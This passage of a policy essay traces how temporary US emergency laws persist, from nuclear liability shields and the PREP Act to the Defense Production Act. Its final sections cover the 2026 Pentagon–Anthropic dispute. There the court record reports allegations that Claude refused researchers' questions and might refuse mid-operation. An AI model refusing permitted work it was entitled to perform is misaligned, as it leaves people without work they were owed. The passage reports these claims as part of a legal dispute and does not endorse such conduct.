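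Accidents and leaks weren't enough to bring the plants under the law either. Mercury had been escaping from Y-12 since 1950, but by 1983 the public knew about it, the 1976 waste law allowed private groups to sue a federal agency, and Tennessee's government was willing to join them. The courts helped less consistently than the Oak Ridge case suggests. In 1992 the Supreme Court protected the department, and Congress overruled the Court.

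The end of the Cold War probably explains why the exemption didn't come back. Rockwell's claim that Rocky Flats couldn't both obey the law and meet its production targets was never tested, because Watkins suspended plutonium work there in November 1989 and it never resumed. If the Soviet threat had been growing, a president could have exempted the plant a year at a time, and Congress might well have gone along. Even in 1984, a judge who had found the department in violation of two laws was unwilling to interfere with weapons production.

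### What never came back

The end of the emergency was not enough to restore outside safety regulation, and the Department of Energy still controlled its own nuclear safety in the 1990s. Resources' *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex* explains that officials had originally justified complete self-regulation by the urgency of making weapons, and that the department kept it for nuclear safety even after the environmental rulings went against it. OSHA didn't get authority over the plants either. High Country News' *Workers need protection* reports a finding by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, that the department was the only federal agency exempt from OSHA regulation.

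In 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the safety board or an independent commission could take over some of the responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of nearly all the department's nuclear sites, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary agreed. The department tested regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at a few sites, then dropped the idea in 1999 under another secretary. No court had ordered the change, and the Atomic Energy Act allowed the department to continue as before.

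Groom Lake, the secret Air Force site in Nevada better known as Area 51, has a much narrower exemption. Former workers sued in 1994, saying that the burning of toxic waste in open pits had made them ill. The EPA inspected the site during the case. According to an appeals decision quoted in MuckRock's *1994-1997 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis*, the trial court ruled that the waste law had no exception for classified information, so the EPA had to publish its findings unless the president exempted the site. President Clinton exempted it in September 1995.

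Taylor had recommended this procedure to the Energy Department eleven years earlier. The exemption lasts one year at a time and covers only rules that would force the disclosure of classified information, so the Air Force still has to handle its waste lawfully. Its limits stayed the same from the 1995 version (White House, 1995) to the one George W. Bush signed in September 2003 (White House, 2003). Unlike the Energy Department's earlier exemption, it has an end date and a defined scope. But the president can renew it without anyone else's approval, as with a national emergency, and workers and neighbours still can't find out what the site burned.

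In April 2026 President Trump used the equivalent clause in the Clean Water Act to exempt Air Force fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada, part of which was already the subject of a lawsuit. The White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) ends the exemption on 20 April 2027. The exemption goes further than the one for Groom Lake because it lifts most of the pollution rules as well as any duty to disclose. The stated reason was military readiness. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Presidential Determination to Support U.S. Air Force* (2026) says the Air Force will still meet the toughest federal standards. The only two sections still in force are those the act doesn't let a president waive.

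### The bill

In June 1987 the Energy Department's under secretary told senators that cleaning up the weapons plants might cost $2 billion to $12 billion. A year later the department expected clean-up and compliance to cost $66 billion, or up to $110 billion in a worse case. According to GAO, the department's environmental liability, the estimated cost of the remaining clean-up, was $544 billion at the end of September 2024. ExchangeMonitor (2024) reported that the liability had grown by about $11 billion in a year, which the department attributed mainly to inflation and to changes in technical approach, scope and regulation.

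These figures aren't adjusted for inflation and don't all cover the same work, but the early guesses were clearly far too low. The current estimate isn't very firm either. GAO (2025) found that the department couldn't adequately support $39.1 billion of the 2024 total. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit* shows that a year later the auditors still wouldn't vouch for the clean-up estimates at Hanford, Savannah River and two other parts of the complex.

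The exemption can't be blamed for the whole sum. Making plutonium produces dangerous waste under any rules, and private chemical companies also dumped theirs freely in the 1950s. A fairer test would be the cost from the years after about 1980, when private firms had to start getting permits and the weapons plants didn't, but nobody seems to have calculated it separately.

### New reactors under the old authority

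A private company that wants to run a power reactor normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which works largely in public. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14301, directing the Energy Department to speed up reactor testing under its own authority. The next month the department announced a Reactor Pilot Program, which aimed to build at least three reactors by 4 July 2026. The department's rules had previously applied to a small number of experimental reactors on government land. The programme extended them to a larger set of commercial designs, several of them under construction outside the national laboratories (NPR, 2026).

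Over the following autumn and winter, officials rewrote the department's internal orders on reactor safety, security and environmental protection. They removed more than 750 pages of requirements, according to a summary by the news site VKTR. Because the orders were internal, the department didn't go through the public comment process that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have used. It shared the new versions with the ten companies in the programme but not with the public. NPR obtained copies in January 2026, and the department put the orders on a laboratory website in February, after a freedom of information request. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* quotes the department's explanation that it wanted "to ensure broad public access".

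In January 2026, the department also proposed relaxing its worker-safety regulations, which apply at its sites in place of OSHA's. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE Proposes Changes to Its Worker Safety and Health Regulations* (2026) reports the department's view that the existing rules were developed around traditional nuclear facilities and can cause delay and uncertainty for newer designs. Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026) also cites cost savings and flexibility as reasons for the change.

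On the day he signed the order on reactor testing, Trump signed two others that mention AI's demand for power. Executive Order 14300, on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists AI among the energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply. Executive Order 14299 requires the Energy Department to begin designating AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities.

The programme's supporters have a reasonable case, since many of the new designs are small and hold far less fuel than an ordinary power station, and the department and its predecessors have run dozens of test reactors in Idaho since the 1950s. Some of the deleted pages may not have made anyone safer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* objects that the old principles incorporated lessons from Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that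 the changes may reach beyond the pilot programme. Outsiders couldn't compare the two sets of rules until the new ones became public, and by then the companies had been designing to them for months.

Unlike the wartime arrangement, the rewritten orders carry no expectation, even an informal one, that the old rules will return, so they aren't strictly an emergency measure. They were possible because Congress had left the department in charge of its own nuclear safety in 1974 and nobody had managed to change that since. The department had a presidential deadline for building the reactors and also decided whether they were safe enough to start.

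## Liability shields that were meant to be temporary

In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress promised that the government would pay for the damage if the companies running nuclear weapons plants caused a nuclear accident. Those companies' successors still have that protection. The act also limited what the owners of nuclear power stations would have to pay. Congress intended both measures to last ten years, but they now expire on 31 December 2065.

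### Who pays, and who takes care

Without a shield, a company that carelessly injures people must compensate them, as far as it and its insurers can pay. Under a cap, injured people bear any loss above a fixed amount unless the government decides to help them. Under an indemnity, the government pays in the company's place. Under full immunity, the company pays nothing, and injured people get only what a public fund will give them.

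A shield can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor owner could spend $3 million a year on a backup cooling system that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The system prevents an average of $5 million of damage a year, which is more than it costs. But if the law limits the owner's liability to $16 billion, the system saves the owner only $800,000 a year, so the owner has no financial reason to buy it.

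The cap matters less if the owner is worth far less than the damage it could cause, as the invented chemical plant's owner is. It also matters less because the owner would lose its reactor in the accident and because a regulator can order it to install the system. A shield therefore reduces safety most when the company is rich and the safety rules are weak. A government that suspends a safety rule and grants a shield in the same emergency removes two reasons to be careful.

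### How Price-Anderson works

Every large American nuclear power station must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in this pool, so the owners' shares could add up to about $15 billion. With the original $500 million and a possible 5 per cent surcharge, the total comes to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

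In return for the cap, reactor owners have to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, and accident victims can claim from a pool that would provide far more than a single bankrupt utility could pay. But each owner pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full contributions would take more than six years.

The owner of the reactor that failed contributes no more to the pool than any other owner, so the pool does little to reward care. It does give owners a reason to watch one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates its members' plants. But contributions were then limited to $5 million a reactor, so the owners were probably worried less about the contributions than about another accident ending the whole industry.

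No American nuclear accident has used up the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

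Reactors below 100 megawatts aren't in the pool. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers damage above that up to a total of $560 million, the same limit as in 1957. These rules matter more now that companies want to build small reactors. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, and a single policy would cover all six.

Contractors at the Energy Department's nuclear sites have a separate arrangement. Their liability is limited to $16.6 billion per accident, and the government reimburses all of it. In 2016 Rockwell and Dow Chemical, which had run Rocky Flats, agreed to pay $375 million to settle a lawsuit by neighbouring property owners, and the government covered the cost. The department can fine contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules, but a fine is small compared with the cost of a major accident.

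### From ten years to 108

Congress passed Price-Anderson with little controversy, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. The congressional committee behind the law expected that within ten years reactor safety would be largely solved and insurers would have enough experience to offer adequate cover themselves.

| Year of law | Expiry date | Main terms or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | August 1967 | $60 million of private insurance, then up to $500 million from the government |
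| 1965 | August 1977 | Government share to shrink as private insurance grew |
| 1975 | August 1987 | Industry pool gradually replaces government money for large reactors |
| 1988 | August 2002 | Contributions rise to $63 million per reactor |
| 2005 | December 2025 | Contributions set at $95.8 million per reactor |
| 2024 | December 2065 | Higher limit for government contractors' accidents abroad |

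Insurers never developed the capacity that Congress expected. The $60 million they offered in 1957 would be worth roughly $690 million today, which is more than they now cover per site. The total available to victims of an accident at a large reactor has more than doubled in real terms, but only because Congress made the industry pay into the pool. The end dates did some good by giving Congress regular occasions to move the cost from taxpayers to reactor owners.

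The Price-Anderson Act's expiry dates apply only to new reactors. A reactor that already has the liability shield keeps it for as long as it operates. Congress let the authority to cover new reactors lapse for about a year from August 1987 and again from the end of 2003 until August 2005. Neither lapse had much effect, since utilities weren't ordering reactors.

The reasons for renewal have changed too, and none of those below implies that the need will ever end. In *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* (2023), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, supported a bill for a 20-year extension. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, emphasises that victims could get their money quickly through a single federal court. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that its indemnity for contractors was cost-effective and "without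 an equivalent and adequate alternative".

In March 2024, Congress extended the Price-Anderson nuclear liability framework by 40 years, twice as long as an earlier bill had proposed. It did so in a large spending law, "with the change of a single number", according to *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

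Congress presented Price-Anderson as temporary, but its aim was to start an industry, so it was not really an emergency measure. The Cold War was under way, and Britain and the Soviet Union already had reactors producing electricity, but no crisis required American utilities to build reactors in 1957. The contractors' indemnity is closer to an emergency measure, because it continued a kind of protection that the army had given Du Pont during the Second World War. The law is still a useful comparison, because if a temporary shield can last this long without a crisis behind it, one adopted in a crisis may also last for reasons that have little to do with the crisis.

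### What is the cap worth?

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to buy insurance for the worst accidents. Its average value to one reactor in one year is roughly

chance of an accident above the cap × (damage − cap)

If an accident causes $100 billion in damage and liability is capped at $16.3 billion, $83.7 billion is uncovered. The subsidy per reactor is then about $84,000 a year if such an accident happens once in every million years of reactor operation, or about $8.4 million a year if it happens once in every 10,000. American reactors haven't run long enough for anyone to determine which of these accident rates is closer to the truth.

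Published estimates of the subsidy that nuclear plants receive from the Price-Anderson Act's liability limit vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred the cost of very large accidents from what insurers charged to cover smaller ones, and estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 terms. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error in that calculation, which reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) put it at about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant.

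If the low estimates are right, critics have less of a subsidy to complain about, but it is also harder to explain why the industry still treats the shield as a condition for building reactors. Part of the explanation is that the average loss is a poor guide to a risk that could ruin a company. A supplier the size of General Electric could lose everything in one accident, and it can't buy $100 billion of insurance. An insurer that did offer it would charge well above the average loss, because nobody knows the odds of an accident. The subsidy is therefore probably larger than the lowest estimates, though nobody can say by how much.

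### The PREP Act

Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act in 2005, after the anthrax letters of 2001 and amid fears of an influenza pandemic. It worried that companies wouldn't make emergency vaccines and drugs if they could be sued over them. The statute is permanent, but the health secretary issues a temporary declaration for each threat, naming the protected products and activities and setting an end date. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) counts ten declarations in effect, including ones for anthrax, Ebola and pandemic influenza.

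The secretary can issue a declaration when there is only a "credible risk" of a future emergency. A declaration can protect manufacturers, distributors, officials who plan a vaccination programme and the people who give the injections. The COVID-19 declaration covers vaccines, drugs, tests and approved masks. It can also protect a clinic that gives its last dose to one patient instead of another.

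People can sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The company must have acted for a wrongful purpose, without justification, and despite an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh the benefit. A manufacturer that merely failed to notice contamination in its factory would normally be safe from a lawsuit.

Everyone else has to apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, usually within a year of receiving the product. It pays for medical costs that insurance hasn't covered, lost income and death benefits, but not for a lawyer. Officials at the health department decide the claims, and applicants can't appeal to a court. The COVID-19 figures come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), published by the agency that runs the programme:

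| COVID-19 claims on 1 June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid | 60 |
| Denied for missing medical records | 2,944 |
| Denied for missing the deadline | 2,633 |
| Denied for insufficient proof or no covered injury | 1,457 |
| Denied because the product wasn't covered or specified | 264 |

Only 1.5 per cent of the decided claims were eligible, but most of the denials were for late or incomplete applications, so that figure is a misleading measure of how officials judge medical evidence. Among claims that reached a decision on the injury, about 7 per cent succeeded. Many of the others may have had no connection with a vaccine, since some of the hundreds of millions of people vaccinated would have fallen ill soon afterwards by coincidence. But the one-year deadline for applying is hard on people whose doctors take eighteen months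 to reach a diagnosis.

The programme wasn't designed for as many claims as the pandemic produced. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reports 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to the pandemic. KFF reports total payments of just over $13 million since 2010 for all products, including $5.9 million to one person. About three quarters of the payments were under $10,000. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July 2026 that the department planned to propose a list of injuries it would presume COVID-19 products had caused. The list would make some claims to the programme easier to prove, but it wouldn't make lawsuits easier.

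### A declaration that outlived the emergency

The health secretary issued the COVID-19 declaration in March 2020, with liability protection due to end in October 2024. Officials amended it ten times by January 2022, mostly to cover more products or more people. In August 2020, for instance, pharmacists gained protection for giving routine childhood vaccines. These weren't for COVID-19, but officials added them because the pandemic had kept children away from doctors.

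The COVID-19 public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. Two days earlier, the secretary had amended the liability declaration to base it on the risk of a future COVID-19 emergency, and extended it to the end of 2024. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) then moved the end date to 31 December 2029, more than six and a half years after the emergency ended. It cites continuing outbreaks, the need to develop and stockpile vaccines, and the convenience of pharmacies, since nearly 90 per cent of Americans live within five miles of one.

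Those are sensible reasons for keeping vaccines available but weaker ones for keeping an emergency shield, because America already has another system for routine vaccines, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Since 1988 the program has found 48 per cent of decided claims eligible and paid out $4.89 billion. Congress would have to tax COVID-19 vaccines before the program could cover them, and bills to move them into it have failed.

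Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the current health secretary, once called a COVID-19 vaccine "the deadliest vaccine ever made". The law lets him amend any part of the declaration without a vote, by publishing a notice, but by mid-2026 he hadn't brought the end date forward. He did end the separate declarations that allow emergency use of unapproved COVID-19 drugs and devices, effective in 2027 for drugs and December 2026 for devices. *HHS Secretary Kennedy terminates EUA authorization declarations*, a legal blog post by thevaccinecourt, explains that this doesn't in itself remove the shield.

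### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers faced enormous claims, and many stopped covering terrorism. Banks are reluctant to lend for a skyscraper that nobody will insure. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and promises that the government will pay part of any very large loss. The act protects insurers from losses that terrorists cause, so it isn't strictly a liability shield, but it raises the same question of when private firms can take back the risk.

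Congress described the federal terrorism insurance programme as temporary and gave it three years, so that private markets could stabilise and build up capacity. It has since renewed the programme four times, most recently to the end of 2027. The programme's latest sponsor says in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026) that insurers have never made a claim on the government under it. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it for another seven years. The Senate approved its own version by unanimous consent on 28 September, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026), but the chambers still had to settle their differences over thresholds.

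Here too Congress has used renewals to reduce the public's share. The government originally agreed to pay 90 per cent of losses above each insurer's deductible. It now pays 80 per cent, the deductibles are higher, and total losses must reach $200 million before it pays anything. The programme lapsed for about two weeks around New Year 2015. BOMA International (2026), which represents commercial building owners and managers, says that borrowers faced technical defaults and delays in financing. BOMA wants another extension, so it has reason to emphasise the disruption, but a longer lapse would be a risky way to find out how much cover insurers would now offer on their own.

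### Would anyone have supplied without a shield?

Companies that want a liability shield have an incentive to threaten to leave the market without one, so the threat alone is weak evidence that they would leave, but some have followed through. In 1976, when American officials feared a swine flu pandemic, insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, and the makers wouldn't release the vaccine until Congress agreed that claims would be brought against the government instead. In the 1980s, some manufacturers left the childhood vaccine market because of lawsuits, and those that stayed raised their prices.

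India offers a better test of whether manufacturers will supply vaccines without a liability shield, because it didn't give Pfizer and Moderna the legal protection they wanted for their COVID-19 vaccines. Neither company sold its vaccine there. Indian manufacturers supplied well over a billion doses without a general shield, although one of them, the Serum Institute, had asked for the same protection. This suggests that some suppliers will refuse to sell without a shield, but not all. However, Indian courts tend to award much less for injuries than American ones, so a manufacturer in the United States would have risked larger losses from lawsuits.

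Even where a shield is necessary, the government doesn't have to make it free. American manufacturers of routine vaccines pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The money goes to people the vaccines injure, so the price of a vaccine includes the cost of its injuries. Manufacturers of emergency vaccines pay no such tax, and compensation depends on what Congress appropriates each year. The government could introduce a tax per dose when emergency purchases end and ordinary sales begin, though it wouldn't suit a product that nobody has bought yet.

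## The Defense Production Act, from the Korean War to AI

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South, so that the Truman administration could steer American industry into war production. Four of the law's seven titles had ended by mid-1953, and the other three are still in force after 76 years.

### Seven titles, three survivors

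| Title | What it let the president do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defence orders ahead of others and allocate materials | In force |
| II | Requisition goods and take property | Ended by 1953 |
| III | Pay or lend to companies so that they produce more | In force |
| IV | Control prices and wages | Ended by 1953 |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Ended by 1953 |
| VI | Restrict consumer and housing credit | Ended by 1953 |
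| VII | Collect information from companies and make agreements with industry | In force |

Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a month and has promised them all to city waterworks. If the Navy places a "rated" order for 40, the factory normally has to accept it, deliver those pumps first and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon rates roughly 300,000 orders in a typical year, most of them routine. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, a broader power that presidents have rarely used since the Korean War.

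Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. Title VII contains the definitions, the sunset clause and several unrelated powers, including one to block certain foreign takeovers.

Price and wage controls ended before the Korean War fighting did. President Eisenhower began lifting them in February 1953, the powers expired at the end of April, and the armistice came in July. Congress restored the power to impose controls in 1970 by adding a new price-control law to a bill extending the Defense Production Act. President Nixon used that law to freeze prices and wages in August 1971, and the law lapsed in 1974. The Defense Production Act now forbids wage and price controls unless Congress first authorises them by joint resolution.

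The four titles that ended affected shoppers, strikers, homebuyers and property owners, who could all see the effects. The surviving titles mostly affect companies that sell to the government, and many of those companies benefit. A defence contractor gets its parts sooner under Title I and may get a subsidy under Title III. A city may never learn that its pumps arrived late because the supplier had to fill defence orders first. The wartime controls fit the same pattern, but the Pentagon also still needed the surviving titles during the Cold War, so low visibility isn't the only possible explanation for their survival.

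### Fifty-three renewals

The Act has had a sunset clause from the beginning. By December 2025, Congress had renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress has extended the Act twice more since then, for a total of at least 55 renewals.

The Act's survival through 53 deadlines is less surprising than it would be if the deadlines had been independent. With an independent 5 per cent chance of ending for good at each one, the Act would have had about a 7 per cent chance (0.95^53) of surviving them all. But the same committees, officials and contractors dealt with many of the deadlines, and each renewal gave companies more time to build their plans around the law. Some renewals were also very short. Congress extended the Act in November 2025 only to the end of January 2026, then to September, then to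 December, and it would be odd to count those as three separate judgements on whether the country needs it.

Temporary laws also differ in how likely they are to end. Suppose half of them have a 1 per cent chance of ending at each deadline and half have a 9 per cent chance, so that the average is still 5. About 59 per cent of the first group would survive 53 deadlines, but less than 1 per cent of the second group would. Overall, about 30 per cent would survive, over four times as many as in the simple calculation, and nearly all the survivors would come from the first group. The renewal record is therefore good evidence that the Defense Production Act is hard to end, but weak evidence of how temporary laws usually fare.

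The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past forty years. The first lapse began in October 1990, while the United States was sending troops to the Gulf after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and lasted until August 1991, months after the war had ended. In the meantime, the Pentagon managed with other laws and its suppliers' cooperation. The second lapse, in October and November 2025, coincided with a government shutdown. Congress revived the law both times.

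Four provisions have no end date: the bar on price controls, a liability shield for companies that obey orders under the Act, the rules for voluntary agreements with industry, and the review of foreign takeovers. The takeover review had lapsed with the rest of the Act in 1990, and Congress made it permanent when it revived the law. Codifying this part of a temporary statute spared it from the later lapse.

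### A growing definition of national defence

The Defense Production Act of 1950 defined "national defense" as the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. Congress added preparation for natural disasters and other emergencies in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. The definition now also includes energy production, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity".

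Presidents have used this latitude repeatedly. In January 2001 Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush ordered suppliers to keep sending natural gas to a California utility that might not be able to pay. During COVID-19 the first Trump and Biden administrations used the Act for vaccines and medical supplies, and Biden later used it for baby formula, munitions and clean energy. President Trump invoked it for minerals in March 2025. In April 2026 he signed five determinations covering coal, oil, natural gas, the electricity grid and large energy projects. By October the government was using the Act's funds for a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

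Funding under the Act has grown too. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview of a pending bill. For 2027 alone, the Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion. The Pentagon has also used the Act to buy shares, although Title III doesn't explicitly mention doing so. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which put the Pentagon on course to become the company's largest shareholder.

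The president can easily set aside some of the limits on Title III. He must normally make certain findings before using it for purchases or subsidies, and he needs an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million to fix a single shortage. But he can waive both requirements during a national emergency, or if he decides that a shortage would severely harm national defence. Trump used the waiver for all five of his energy determinations in April 2026, and Biden had used it in 2023.

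In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) blames administrations of both parties for an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". That description seems fair, though Congress was responsible for some of the expansion. Higgs described a similar pattern in agencies from the First World War that survived by finding new missions. But the Act's opponents have mostly attacked particular uses of it. In the last Congress, members introduced bills to stop presidents from using it for electric vehicles or solar panels. A party that expects to win the presidency again has a reason to restrict its rival's projects while keeping the law itself.

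### An AI safeguard built on a wartime law

In October 2023 President Biden used Title VII to require reports on AI. His executive order covered any company training a potentially dangerous model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

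The legal basis was the president's power to obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. Critics argued that Congress had meant this for surveys of the defence industry, not for continuous supervision of a new technology. The administration answered that a government responsible for national defence needs to know what the most capable AI systems can do. No court ruled on the dispute. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

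The reporting duty, imposed under a statute more than seventy years old, lasted less than fifteen months. Biden had created it without a vote in Congress, so Trump could end it the same way. Even if Trump had kept it, the legal authority for it would have lapsed with most of the Act in October 2025.

### The threat against Anthropic

Anthropic was already supplying its Claude AI models to the Pentagon when the two began to dispute how the military could use them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains that the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limits were AI safeguards set by contract rather than by law.

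In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to drop its limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon said that if Anthropic refused, it could use the Defense Production Act to compel the company, or declare the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

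An order of this kind would have combined an emergency control with a safety exemption, which are usually separate measures. It would have given the government more power over a company and removed a safeguard. It could also have shielded the company from liability, because the Act protects companies from damages for what they do to comply with an order.

The Act's legal protection for companies that follow government orders has limits. Several chemical companies made Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, under government contracts backed by the Act. In 1984 they agreed to pay $180 million to settle with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. Two of the companies sought reimbursement from the government, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996. It held that the Act gives a company a defence in court but doesn't oblige the government to pay if the company loses or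 settles. An AI company that obeyed an order to remove a safeguard could therefore still face years of litigation over the results.

### New terms or a new model

The Pentagon's threat could have meant either an order to supply the existing Claude under a contract without the two limits, or an order to retrain Claude to do things it had been refusing to do.

The government has a respectable argument for the first. Title I lets the president require anyone able to perform a contract to accept it, and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic was already selling Claude to the Pentagon, so the order wouldn't have required it to make a new product. And a supplier that could attach any condition to a rated order could defeat the purpose of the Act.

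Anthropic could have answered that Title I is about which customers get served first, and that nobody was ahead of the Pentagon for Claude. Commerce Department regulations also let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". If Anthropic imposed the same limits on its other customers, it could have argued that those limits were such terms. The Pentagon might have replied that the phrase covers things like price and delivery, not how a buyer uses the product. The regulations also let the department order a supplier to accept anyway, so this protection depends partly on the government choosing not to do that.

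If Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse a task, Claude might have kept refusing it even under a new contract. The Pentagon would then have needed the second kind of order.

That would have stretched the Act much further. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without those refusals was a different product. The government's best precedent is probably General Motors, a car company that made ventilators under the Act in 2020. But General Motors had already started working on them with a specialist firm, and it didn't fight the order in court.

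An order to retrain Claude might also violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, because Anthropic decides what Claude should and shouldn't say much as a publisher decides what to print. The government would argue that it was buying a tool and that nobody would mistake the output for Anthropic's opinion. The Supreme Court hasn't settled how far the First Amendment protects the training of an AI model, so neither side could have been confident of winning.

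The government could not simply have taken the model under the surviving parts of the Act. The power to requisition property was in Title II, which Congress let expire in 1953. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 1952 that Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The expiry of Title II therefore still limited what the Pentagon could threaten in 2026.

### Blacklisted instead

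The Pentagon didn't carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on these arguments. Hegseth announced that he would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and four days later, on 3 March, he signed the formal determination. He relied on two laws, a military procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court.

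In August a federal judge in California found that the procurement statute didn't allow the designation, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

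Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the appeals court accepted the California judge's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The procurement statute requires such a motive, but the majority thought the 2018 law required only a reasonable belief that the company posed a risk. It found grounds for that belief in evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required a malicious motive.

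The majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates, though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the supplied version once it was in use. This reasoning could apply to almost any AI company that keeps improving its product. A company that writes limits into its contracts, and points to them when a customer wants to cross them, also creates the kind of evidence the Pentagon used.

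Seventeen former national security officials also argued, in a brief on 20 October, that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation. They said that Hegseth had made up his mind before completing the review the law requires, and that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. The government replies that the military shouldn't have to depend on a supplier that may object in the middle of an operation. That is a real concern, but the military could address it by buying from someone else, without also telling contractors to stop using Claude in their defence work.

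Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to deny the request, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Until Anthropic wins, contractors that use Claude on Pentagon work are taking a legal risk, despite the ruling in California.

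### A bill to tie the Act to declared emergencies

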